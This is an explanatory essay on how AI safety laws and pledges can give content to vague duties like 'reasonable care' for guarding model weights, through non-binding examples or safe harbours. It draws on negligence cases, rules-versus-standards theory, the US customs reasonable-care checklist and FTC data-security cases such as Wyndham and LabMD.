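# Non-binding examples and safe harbours in AI safety laws and commitments

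## Vague duties and the ways to give them content

Safety laws and voluntary pledges often set a standard of conduct without specifying what it involves. A law might require an AI company to "take reasonable care to keep model weights from being stolen". Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model responds to an input. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or the safeguards the developer has put around it. The duty states the aim but leaves the company to work out whether it must vet its staff, buy special hardware or keep the weights on machines with no internet connection.

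Lawmakers and companies commonly clarify a vague duty in two ways. One is to add illustrative measures, also called non-binding examples, which show what the duty may involve, though taking such a measure does not prove compliance and omitting it does not prove breach. The other is to add a safe harbour, which treats anyone who takes the stated measures as having met the duty. Several other legal forms lie between these two.

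Companies can take many possible measures to protect model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 distinct lines of attack and defined five levels of security to match attackers of rising ability. The RAND researchers warn, in a passage quoted in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from the others. A follow-up, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers know-how, which is harder to guard because, unlike weights, nobody can isolate it as a single digital object. RAND describes the newer framework as "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what a company could do against a given attacker, but how much of that the company owes to other people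 is a legal question.

Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have the most at stake. Several have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These policies mix firm promises with loose ones. The findings in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) state that collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers "taking due care", which is again a quality of conduct. The act also requires the largest developers to write, implement and publish such a framework.

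### How courts judge reasonable care

Reasonable care is the care that a sensible person or firm would take in the same circumstances. In American law it is part of negligence law, which makes people who carelessly harm others pay for the damage. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, gives three primary factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have removed or reduced the risk. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook, reproduces these factors. According to *Torts notes*, a course outline, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct fell below the required care and that it caused the harm.

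Judge Learned Hand expressed these factors as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the evening before. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

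He called the probability that a barge breaks away *P*, the injury if she does *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions *B*. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand did not put figures on any of the three factors, but reasoned in words. The wartime harbour was full, tugs were moving barges all day, and somebody was likely to do the work in haste. Against this, he wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

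Invented figures show how the comparison would work for model weights. Suppose that a theft would cause $500 million of harm and that the chance of one is 3 per cent a year. A system that stops any single employee from copying the weights alone would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent. The system would reduce the expected yearly loss from $15 million to $5 million, which is far more than it costs, so going without it is negligent. A further measure that costs $4 million and cuts the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves only $2.5 million, so reasonable care does not require it. But nobody knows the real chance of a theft. If the system cuts it from 0.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it saves only $1 million, and the company was right to go without it.

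The comparison also requires a specific precaution. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes a procedure in which the judge or jury assigns values to the harm and its probability, proposes what a reasonable person would have done, and then assesses the burden of doing it. Because this happens after the event, a company under a bare duty of care may first learn in court which precaution determines whether it was negligent.

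Earlier cases are of limited help in working out what a vague duty requires. Before stating his formula, Hand reviewed a century of decisions on absent bargees. In one, the court found fault with a cargo boat whose bargee had gone ashore for breakfast. In another, it excused a barge whose bargee had been away from nine in the morning until half past one. The facts differed, since the man at breakfast must have known that dock workers tended to cast off his lines, and Hand took the whole series as evidence that no general rule was possible.

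Doing what its competitors do is not a sure defence for a company facing this uncertainty, as an earlier case about tugboats shows. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper*, each towing three coal barges north from Virginia, both lost their last barge in a gale off New Jersey. The government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tugs on the same run had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had received radio reports. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received none. They carried only their masters' private radios, one of them home-made, and neither worked properly. No statute required tugs of this type to carry a radio.

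In S.D.N.Y.'s *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the judgment of the federal trial court in Manhattan, the judge based the owner's duty on custom. He accepted that the use of radio on coastwise tugs was almost universal; one captain had put it at 90 per cent. On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with receivers and that there was no general custom. He held the owner liable anyway, because a reliable set cost little and warned of dangers that the crew could learn of in no other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but is never the measure of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Lawyers still remember the case for this statement, although it went further than the case required, since by Hand's own account some tugs had radios and some did not.

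Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the case to frontier AI in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that because American courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice, a voluntary document can carry legal weight without a statute behind it. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. (They also describe going without a radio as common practice in 1928, which neither court found.) The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that following such a document would protect a developer. A court could treat the NIST framework as good evidence of what careful developers do and still decide, on Hand's reasoning, that a developer who followed all of it should have done more.

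### Rules, standards and who pays for the answer

In legal theory, a duty such as reasonable care is a *standard*. It describes conduct in general terms, and courts or regulators decide case by case what it requires. A *rule* specifies what is required before anyone acts. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a speed limit is a rule. For model weights, a rule might read "store weights only on machines with no connection to the internet".

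*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of cost. Working out what conduct the law should require takes study, expert advice and argument. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this work once, in advance. A standard saves the lawmaker that effort, but each company then has to predict what a court would decide, and the court has to work out the answer when a dispute reaches it.

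A rule's advantage over a standard therefore grows with how often the situation comes up. If a rule costs *R* more to make than a standard, and saves companies and courts *s* each time the question comes up, then after *n* times the rule is cheaper overall if *n* × *s* exceeds *R*. If a regulator would spend $1 million to establish how developers should store model weights, and a clear answer would save $50,000 in legal advice each time, the rule would pay for itself after twenty occasions. For an event that may happen once in a decade, or never, most of the million would be wasted.

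Differences between cases, by contrast, favour standards. A lawmaker who writes one simple rule for very different companies will forbid some harmless conduct and permit some that is dangerous. A more detailed rule can avoid this, but the lawmaker then has to analyse many situations that may never arise, whereas a court applying a standard has to analyse only the one before it. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can a court's reading of a standard. Kaplow's distinction between them, restated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), is whether the detail comes when the lawmaker issues the command or when someone judges conduct under it.

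The third consideration is who pays to find out what the law requires, because this affects behaviour as well as budgets. People are more likely to act on a rule if they can learn its content cheaply. Under a standard, some will pay for good advice and others will guess.

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops Kaplow's assumption that the lawmaker can discover what compliance costs. In its model, a firm can take a safety measure that benefits everyone else. The measure costs low-cost firms less than that benefit and high-cost firms more, and only the firm knows which kind it is. A regulator who sets a rule must guess at the mix of firms, while one who announces a standard can watch what firms do and set the requirement afterwards with better information. This delay is costly for firms, because those that did too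 much have wasted money and those that did too little have to make expensive changes later.

The advantage of waiting shrinks when one firm is large. In an example from Kotowski and colleagues, a single bank must decide how much capital to hold. If later changes are costly, the bank starts low because it expects the regulator to decide that a correction isn't worth the cost. A rule prevents this. Many small banks would not have the same influence over the regulator. Frontier AI developers are few and large, so they are closer to the single bank. However, the model also assumes that the regulator can observe exactly what firms have done, which is a strong assumption for security measures inside an AI company.

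### Degrees of legal effect

A lawmaker can avoid choosing between a pure rule and a pure standard by keeping the standard and attaching a list of measures, as American customs law does with a checklist for importers. The list's value to a company depends on the legal effect the lawmaker gives it. The table shows the usual positions, though individual statutes vary, especially on proof. "Challenger" means whoever alleges a breach, whether an injured person or a regulator.

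| Legal form | If the company takes the listed measure | If the company omits it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare standard | There is no list. Any sensible measure is evidence of care. | The omission counts against the company if a reasonable firm would have taken the measure. | The challenger proves that care fell short. |
| Non-binding examples | This supports the company's case but does not prove compliance. | This does not prove breach. The company may rely on other measures. | The challenger proves that care fell short. |
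| Factors a court must weigh | The court must take the measure into account, and other factors may outweigh it. | The court must take the omission into account, and other factors may outweigh it. | The challenger proves breach. Both sides bring evidence on the factors. |
| Comply or explain | The company has met the default. | The company complies only if it states why it departed and what it does instead. | The company produces the explanation. The challenger shows that it is missing or inadequate. |
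| Affirmative defence | The company defeats the claim, even if the challenger has otherwise made out a case. | The company loses the defence. It is not in breach for that reason alone. | The company raises the defence and proves that it followed the recognised measures. The challenger proves the underlying breach. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes compliance for the time being. | No presumption arises, and the ordinary standard applies. | The company shows that it took the measures. The challenger may then prove that it breached the duty all the same. |
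| Full safe harbour | The company has met the duty, and the challenger cannot argue that the measures were too weak. | The ordinary standard applies. | The company shows that it took the measures. The challenger may dispute only that. |

European Union law has its own version of the rebuttable presumption, called the presumption of conformity. A product or model that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a published technical specification that European standards bodies draft at the request of the European Commission.

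A provision can be both a safe harbour and an affirmative defence, because "safe harbour" describes the result and "affirmative defence" indicates who has to establish it. California's Proposition 65 obliges businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of more than 900 listed chemicals, but only where the exposure exceeds a level set for the chemical. Mondaq's *Can Your Company Use the Safe Harbor Defense to Escape Liability* explains that lawyers call this exception the "safe harbor" affirmative defence, and that the burden shifts to the business once somebody sues. "Safe harbour" can also mean legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models, but that is not the meaning here.

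Failing to take the measures in a safe harbour is not in itself a breach. Morse's *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) describes such provisions as stating that particular facts comply with the law and as "otherwise silent". Her example in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) is E-Verify, a federal database that American employers can use to check whether a new employee may work in the country. An employer who uses it faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Other proof, such as a green card, is still valid. Yet some employers refuse anyone the database does not confirm, including people whose names have changed or been misspelled, because a single check is cheaper than training staff to read other documents.

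Morse found the same habit among school districts. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told districts that having no more than 8.5 per cent of their pupils in special education would not raise an audit flag. Districts were still allowed to exceed that share. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent, almost exactly the threshold, though these figures alone cannot show how much of the fall the threshold caused. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

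## The "reasonable care" checklist in American customs law

Importers to the United States must declare what their goods are, what they are worth and which country they come from. Identifying the goods is often the hardest part. The importer has to pick a heading in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, which sets a rate of duty for each kind of product, and a wrong heading can lead the government to collect too little duty. Before 1993, many importers left the declaration to a customs broker, an agent who prepares and files the paperwork, and the Customs Service had final responsibility for making sure it was correct.

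The Customs Modernization Act of 1993 requires importers to use "reasonable care" when declaring the classification, value and rate of duty, but it does not define the phrase. Congress passed the Act as part of the law that implemented the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to the Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill, *North American Free Trade Agreement Implementation Act*, importers gained a right to clear information about the rules, called "informed compliance", and in exchange took on a share of the responsibility for accurate declarations.

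### The aids in the committee reports

House Report 103-361, on the same bill, lists ways for an importer to show reasonable care. Judge Judith Barzilay quoted the list in *United States v. Optrex America, Inc* (2008), a decision of the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes. An importer "should consider" one or more aids "to establish evidence of proper compliance". It can ask the Customs Service for guidance or a formal ruling. It can also consult a broker, customs consultant, accountant or lawyer, or use its own staff if they know customs law. The wording is firmer for classification problems, where the committee "expects" the importer to consult a lawyer or an employee with technical expertise in the goods.

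The House report gives fixed answers in two examples. An importer who fails to follow a binding ruling lacks reasonable care. An importer who has an honest professional disagreement with Customs over a technical classification doesn't lack reasonable care, unless the disagreement has no reasonable basis, as when someone declares snow skis as water skis. The agency's own penalty guidelines keep the ski example but soften the first one, so that Customs "may consider" the failure to follow a ruling a lack of reasonable care.

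The Senate Finance Committee gave much the same list, adding laboratory analysis as an aid, and wrote that an importer who takes these steps "will be presumed to have acted with 'reasonable care'". This rebuttable presumption would have made the aids far more valuable to importers. But Congress did not put it in the statute, and a committee report does not bind a court.

### Questions in place of rules

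The Customs Service at first considered much stricter rules than a list of suggestions. *1996 Developments in Customs and Trade Law*, a review by the customs law firm Barnes, Richardson & Colburn, describes an early discussion document. Under it, an importer who followed one of the agency's publications would have shown reasonable care until the agency replaced or amended that publication. Failing to follow one would "generally constitute the failure to exercise reasonable care". The document would therefore have created a safe harbour for importers who followed the publications, but also made following them close to compulsory.

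The agency dropped the idea. The U.S. Customs Service's *Reasonable Care Checklist*, a notice published on 4 December 1997, gives the reasons. Customs wrote that a regulation or policy statement on reasonable care might help a large multinational importer but be "harmful, impractical, intrusive" for a small one. This is Kaplow's point that a single rule works badly when companies differ. Customs also wanted a format it could expand as trade changed, without amending a statute or regulation.

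The notice sets out the checklist as 53 numbered questions, grouped under headings such as classification, valuation and country of origin. They include whether the importer has obtained a ruling on the classification of its goods and, if so, has reliable procedures for following it. Others are whether the nature of the goods suggests a laboratory analysis, and whether the importer knows how its goods are made from the raw materials onwards, who makes them and where. Clothing importers get nine extra questions for dealings with suppliers that the government has publicly listed for false documents or disguised shipments. One of these is whether the importer has visited the supplier's premises and confirmed that it can produce the goods.

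Customs said that the questions "cannot be exhaustive or encyclopedic", because every import transaction is different, and that they have "no legal, binding or precedential effect on Customs or the importing community". It added that the list is "not an attempt to create a presumption of negligence". An importer therefore does not break the law merely by answering no to a question, and Customs has not promised to take no action against an importer who answers yes to all 53.

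The list is less optional than the disclaimers suggest, because many of the questions restate existing duties. An importer must give a correct tariff classification whether or not it is on the checklist, but a factory visit is just one way to check where goods come from. Some questions cite the statute behind them, but the notice never separates duties from suggestions, so only readers who already know the law can tell them apart. By statute, an importer who relies solely on information from one of the listed clothing suppliers has not exercised reasonable care, and the nine questions are suggestions about what else to do.

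### Objections to the list

Most of the comments on the draft were positive, but one commenter complained that "assiduous compliance with the list for every entry" would take an impossible amount of time and money. The U.S. Customs Service replied that it did not expect every importer to ask every question about every shipment. That is a fair answer to the complaint about time and money, but importers still have to guess which questions matter for their own goods.

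Commenters worried most often about the word "expert". The checklist has several questions about whether the importer has consulted one, and commenters pointed out that unlicensed people were selling customs advice under that name. Customs kept the word because the committee reports allowed for consultants as well as lawyers and licensed brokers. It added that an importer bears some responsibility for checking its adviser's experience and credentials, especially if the adviser has no licence. So an importer that consults an expert is also expected to take reasonable care in choosing one.

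Another commenter objected to a question about whether different ports treat identical goods differently and, if so, whether the importer has told Customs. The commenter thought the agency was responsible for keeping ports consistent. Customs answered that it did not think it reasonable for an importer who discovers such a difference to stay silent. This answer is hard to reconcile with the disclaimers, because the agency was using a document without legal effect to declare a particular omission unreasonable.

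Customs did accept one proposal, from several commenters who wanted credit for good procedures. It reworded many questions to ask whether the importer has done something "or established reliable procedures" for doing it. The change also partly addresses the complaint about time, because a company can set up a procedure once and use it for thousands of shipments.

The agency's successor, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), kept both the list and its disclaimers. Ascent Logistics, a freight company, describes a September 2017 edition that still includes a question about whether importers have access to the regulations and the tariff schedule. CBP's *Reasonable Care* (2020) repeats the sentence about the presumption of negligence. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Reasonable Care* says the agency has never turned reasonable care into "a checklist with a passing score". Yet practitioners do not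 treat the guidance as optional. Crowell & Moring's *Customs 101 Importation Process Basics* tells importers that Customs expects them to consult its publications as part of reasonable care.

### The importer has to prove its care

Customs penalty law reverses the usual burden of proof in negligence cases. Section 592 of the Tariff Act forbids anyone to bring in goods by a false and material statement through fraud, gross negligence or negligence. A statement is material if it could influence what Customs does, so a wrong tariff heading will usually qualify. In a negligence case, the government only has to prove that the importer made such a statement, and the importer must then prove that it was not negligent. The Federal Circuit, which hears customs appeals, explained in *United States v. Ford Motor Co.* (2006) that the defendant "must affirmatively demonstrate that it exercised reasonable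 care under the circumstances" (quoted in Barzilay).

Customs' promise that its checklist creates no presumption of negligence gives importers little protection, because the statute already requires them to disprove negligence once the government has shown the false statement. In practice, the checklist shows importers what evidence they can use in their defence. Anyone who copies its wording into another field should first check who has the burden of proof. If an AI law used the same questions and disclaimers but required the regulator to prove carelessness, a developer who ignored the list would be in a much stronger position than an importer who did.

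Penalties for negligence are moderate by corporate standards. Section 592 caps them at the domestic value of the goods or twice the duties, taxes and fees that the government lost or might have lost, whichever is lower. If the false statement did not affect the duty, the cap is 20 per cent of the dutiable value, the value on which Customs calculates duty. For a company that imports goods worth $1 million, the penalty can reach $100,000 if its mistake costs the government $50,000, and $200,000 if the mistake costs the government nothing.

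These are maximum penalties. The judge sets the amount afresh, with no presumption in favour of the maximum, but some importers still have to pay it. In *United States v. International Trading*, as covered by Midpage, the defendants offered no mitigating evidence, and the court imposed the maximum of $691,311.54, twice the unpaid duties.

### How judges have used the aids

Hiring a broker is one of the aids in the House report, and in *United States v. Golden Ship Trading Company*, Barzilay (2001) had to decide whether it was enough. An exporter had told Joanne Wu that he ran a T-shirt factory in the Dominican Republic. She formed a company to import the shirts and hired a licensed broker, who prepared the documents using information from the exporter. The exporter was actually making the bodies of the shirts in China and only sewing on the sleeves in the Dominican Republic, so the shirts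 counted as Chinese under the rules of the time. Wu signed declarations that gave their origin as the Dominican Republic.

Wu argued that the fraud was too elaborate for her to detect, since a team of Customs investigators had struggled with it. The argument has some force, but Wu had not tried to detect it. Asked whether she had discussed where the fabric came from, she testified, "I never asked." She also had not asked the broker where he got his information. Barzilay held Wu liable for negligence, writing that reasonable care "may not have guaranteed success" but that Wu could not claim checking would have been useless when she had done none.

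The shipments dated from 1992 and 1993, and Barzilay applied the 1992 penalty guidelines, which already defined negligence as a failure of reasonable care, so she did not need the checklist. Still, Wu failed to ask the checklist's question about who makes the goods and where. The decision also suggests that reasonable care can require little. Barzilay indicated that asking about the origin of the shirts, or checking the exporter's credentials and business, would at least have given Wu an argument.

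*Optrex* is a harder case, because the importer was a technically competent company with lawyers. Optrex imported liquid crystal display panels from Japan and declared them under the heading for signalling apparatus, which carried a lower duty than the one for liquid crystal devices. In September 1997 the Federal Circuit decided, in a case about another company, Sharp, that similar panels belonged under the higher-duty heading. Eight weeks later Optrex's lawyers wrote to the company. They doubted its panels were like Sharp's, but advised it several times to seek a binding ruling. Optrex never did, and kept using the old heading. The case covered 535 shipments between October 1997 and June 1999. Customs at first claimed about $2 million in lost revenue and $4 million in penalties.

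Optrex's defence looked respectable. At an earlier stage of the case, recorded in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *United States v. Optrex Am., Inc* (2006), it claimed to have consulted its lawyers, its broker and Customs, all of which appear among the aids. It also argued that the law does not require every importer to seek a binding ruling. Customs officials had themselves disagreed, and in 1991 a national import specialist had concluded that the panels belonged under the heading Optrex used.

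Evidence at trial undermined most of this. The broker testified that Optrex had told it which heading to use and had not asked for advice. None of the company's witnesses knew enough customs law to classify a panel. The only expert advice left to rely on was from its lawyers, and Optrex had not followed it. Barzilay found that the letter placed "an affirmative duty on Optrex to actively respond", though she did not hold that every importer must seek a ruling. She gave more weight to Optrex's failure to respond to the letter than to its claim of a good-faith disagreement.

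Under *Optrex*, importers were therefore free not to use the aids, but they could not ignore the results if they did. A company that asks for advice may also have to show it to the other side. According to Barnes, Richardson & Colburn's *CIT Decision Finds Importer Negligent For Failing To Exercise Reasonable Care*, the court had ruled in 2004 that the government could obtain the lawyers' advice because Optrex relied on having consulted them. Avoiding advice for this reason would be a poor strategy, since the importer carries the burden of proof and would have nothing to show in court. Without the letter, Optrex would have had no qualified advice.

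A wrong classification does not by itself prove that an importer failed to use reasonable care. In 2006 and 2007, Horizon Products imported plywood under duty-free provisions that did not apply to it. According to *There is a Trial on the Horizon* (2015), a post on a customs law blog, the company conceded the mistake and about $70,000 in unpaid duties. The government sought $394,794 in duties and penalties. In *United States v. Horizon Products International, Inc*, the U.S. Court of International Trade awarded the duties and interest but refused to decide the penalty without a trial, where Horizon could still try to prove that it had been careful.

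### Binding rulings

An importer who wants more certainty than the checklist offers can ask Customs for a binding ruling. The importer describes the goods, and the agency states in advance how it will classify them, value them or determine their origin. In *Public Law 103-182* (1993), the U.S. Congress provided for regulations on issuing such rulings before the goods enter the country. Rulings are free, according to Mondaq's *What Is an Importer's Reasonable Care Standard*, but the importer has to prepare the request, wait for the answer and risk an unwelcome one. The importer cannot safely ignore an unwelcome ruling, given what the House report says about importers who do.

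A ruling is in effect a rule for one importer and one set of facts. It largely avoids the wasted effort that worried Kaplow, because Customs does the work only when somebody has a real question. The agency also publishes past rulings in a searchable database, so importers can see how it has treated similar goods, which they can't learn from the checklist.

Importers can keep trading while they wait for a ruling. For one group of displays, Optrex's lawyers had proposed that the company pay the higher duty while it asked for a ruling, request that Customs delay its final calculation, and claim a refund if the answer was favourable. This would have preserved Optrex's legal argument but tied up some cash for a while.

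Rulings suit customs because the questions are narrow. Customs can look at a sample or a specification and name a tariff heading. An agency would find it much harder to rule in advance that a developer's plan for guarding model weights amounts to reasonable care, because the answer depends on attackers whose methods change. A ruling on a narrower point, such as whether a particular way of storing the weights is acceptable, seems more feasible, but the agency would still need staff who could judge it.

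### Whether care has come to mean agreement

Some customs lawyers complain that the reasonable care standard has moved closer to requiring importers to agree with the agency. Sandra Liss Friedman made this argument in a 2008 article criticising a Customs publication on sales between related companies, such as a parent and its subsidiary. In these sales, the importer must show that the declared price is acceptable despite the relationship. The publication did not state that an importer who analyses its documents in good faith has met the standard. Friedman feared that an importer who collected what it believed to be sufficient evidence would be considered careless merely because Customs later rejected its conclusion.

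If the agency did take that view, it would contradict both the House report, which protects honest disagreement, and its own 1997 notice, in which the U.S. Customs Service wrote that "not every incident of non-compliance involves a failure to exercise reasonable care". The court decisions give the complaint only modest support. Horizon kept its defence after admitting that it was wrong. Optrex lost its defence, but it had disregarded an appeals court decision and its own lawyers, which is much worse than disagreeing with an official. The complaint is a better description of what happens outside court. A company has good reason to adopt the agency's view, even where it thinks the agency is mistaken, because the company must prove its own care and the agency can seek twice the lost duty.

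A later decision raised a different doubt about the aids. In *Trek Leather* (2014), the full Federal Circuit held the president of a clothing importer personally liable for negligence, even though the company was the importer of record. Lawrence Friedman (2014), in *Trek Leather and the Decline of Reasonable Care*, pointed out that the statutory duty of reasonable care applies to importers of record, while the ban on negligence applies to everyone who introduces goods. If courts come to treat these as two separate tests, an importer who relied on a licensed broker might pass the first, as the House report indicates, but still fail the second. Friedman called this possible but did not predict it. He thought people who had taken reasonable steps and kept a record of what they relied on were in much the same position as before.

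## "Reasonable" data security in the United States, with and without a safe harbour

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, began taking action against weak data security in 2005, it relied on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which does not mention computers. Most American companies that held their customers' personal data then had no statutory standard of reasonable care for protecting it, and no official guide to what such care involved. Importers have a "reasonable care" standard in customs law and an official list of questions to go with it.

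Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" vague when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. A Senate committee considered listing unfair practices but gave up because, as the Third Circuit recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Congress could write 20 practices into the law and it would still be possible to "invent others". Since 1994, the statute has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

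The FTC applied this test to data security case by case. *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports more than 50 actions by August 2015. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so courts rarely ruled on what the law required. For guidance, a company could read the FTC's complaints, which list what another company allegedly failed to do, its consent orders, which set out what that company agreed to do, or the guidebook for businesses it published in 2007. None of these documents was binding on companies that had not agreed to a consent order.

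### Wyndham's complaint that nobody had told it the rules

Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They took the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, hotels using the Wyndham brand stored card details in readable text, and anyone could log in remotely to at least one hotel's system with "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both user name and password. Wyndham also failed to check its network for the malware from the first attack, which the hackers used again in the second. Wyndham did not notice the second attack for two months.

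Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. The Constitution's Due Process Clause forbids punishing people under a law that gives no fair notice of what it prohibits. Wyndham said it was entitled to a strict version of this protection, under which a company must be able to know an agency's interpretation of the law with "ascertainable certainty".

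The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the strict version did not apply. Courts use it when they defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The agency may then choose any reasonable reading, including a harsher one than a judge would have chosen, so companies need clear warning of its choice. But Wyndham had insisted, on seven occasions by the court's count, that no FTC rule or decision deserved deference. In that case, the judges would have to interpret the statute for themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. (The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference for statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the lower standard should now apply more often.)

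A civil law that regulates business fails the lower standard only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The court found that the unfairness test easily passes. The test compares the likely harm to consumers at a given level of security with the cost of improving that security, which is close to Hand's formula for negligence. The judges accepted that some cases would be hard to call, but held that companies have no right to a law precise enough to eliminate them.

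On the FTC's account, Wyndham's case was not a close one, because critical points in its network had no firewall at all, rather than a weak one. After the second attack, at the latest, the company had reason to expect that a court might find against it. The court therefore rejected Wyndham's fair-notice argument. It also held that the FTC can treat poor data security as an unfair practice, but did not decide whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair.

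The FTC's non-binding guidance helped to defeat Wyndham. The 2007 guidebook's checklist for a "sound data security plan" recommends firewalls and strong passwords and suggests that companies consider encryption, but does not state that the law requires any of them. The court agreed with Wyndham that such a document could not provide ascertainable certainty, but thought it could have helped the company to see that its practices might be unlawful. The court also compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, and found that all five in the earlier complaint closely matched allegations against Wyndham. It considered the consent orders "of little use", because they contain no admission of liability and deal with future conduct.

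It is less clear that companies knew to look at FTC complaints. The judges conceded that it may be unfair to expect a business in 2008 to have studied them. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to do so, its lawyer could not give an example. This did not help Wyndham, which never claimed to be unaware of the complaints. The case still shows how one-sided non-binding examples can be. The guidebook made it harder for a company to say that liability came as a surprise, but following all of it did not guarantee protection from liability.

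### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, had a rule against installing unauthorised programs, but in 2005 somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager set it to share her documents folder, which came to include a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2008 a security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the file-sharing network. LabMD refused, and the file reached the FTC in 2009.

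The FTC's complaint covered much more than LimeWire. It alleged a series of failures, including poor staff training and out-of-date operating systems, that "taken together" made LabMD's security unreasonable. An administrative judge dismissed the case because he found no proof of substantial injury to consumers. The FTC's commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information for at least 20 years.

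In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the order was unenforceable and set it aside. He reasoned that it did not require LabMD to stop any particular practice and gave no way to tell when the company's new programme would be good enough. He assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security was unlawful.

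Tjoflat used an imaginary hearing to explain the problem. The FTC claims LabMD has broken the order by leaving out a measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge orders *x* anyway, the FTC may return to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect running the company.

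Courts routinely decide between rival experts in ordinary negligence cases. Such disagreement is a bigger problem under an FTC order because of the consequences of violating one. The penalty at the time was up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued, so a violation lasting a year could bring a penalty of more than $15 million. In contempt proceedings, which Tjoflat used for his example, the FTC also has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. He wrote that penalising someone for violating an imprecise order may itself deny due process.

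*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are therefore compatible on this point. A law can require reasonable security without listing measures, but an order that exposes one company to penalties has to be more specific. Tjoflat suggested that an order telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs might have survived.

Supporters of the FTC took some comfort from the opinion. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, pointed out that the court had criticised the wording of the order, not the FTC's theory of unfairness. It also argued that the FTC's complaints and settlements already work like a body of non-binding precedent that is consistent and based on industry standards. This fairly describes how a specialist lawyer might use them, but it is less convincing for the settlement orders, which the Third Circuit thought were little help in working out what the law requires.

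### More specific orders

The FTC rewrote its standard order in 2019. In a January 2020 blog post, Andrew Smith, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described three changes in seven recent orders, including one against the credit bureau Equifax. He attributed the changes to a public hearing in December 2018 and to the *LabMD* decision.

The first change responds most directly to Tjoflat. Companies still have to run a comprehensive security programme, but must also take specific measures against the problems alleged in the complaint. Smith's examples include yearly staff training, encryption and a system for installing software updates. Under the second change, the outside assessors who check the programme every two years must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC can refuse to approve an assessor who does poor work. Under the third, the company must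 present its written programme to its board every year, and a senior officer must certify to the FTC that the company has complied.

Smith cited research to support the third change, including a study that he said found breaches were 35 per cent less likely when the head of information security belongs to top management and has access to the board. The sentence he quotes from the study is about breach *reports* and the involvement of an IT executive, which is a narrower finding. Companies that promote such executives may also be more careful in other ways, so the figure is weak evidence that the new orders prevent breaches.

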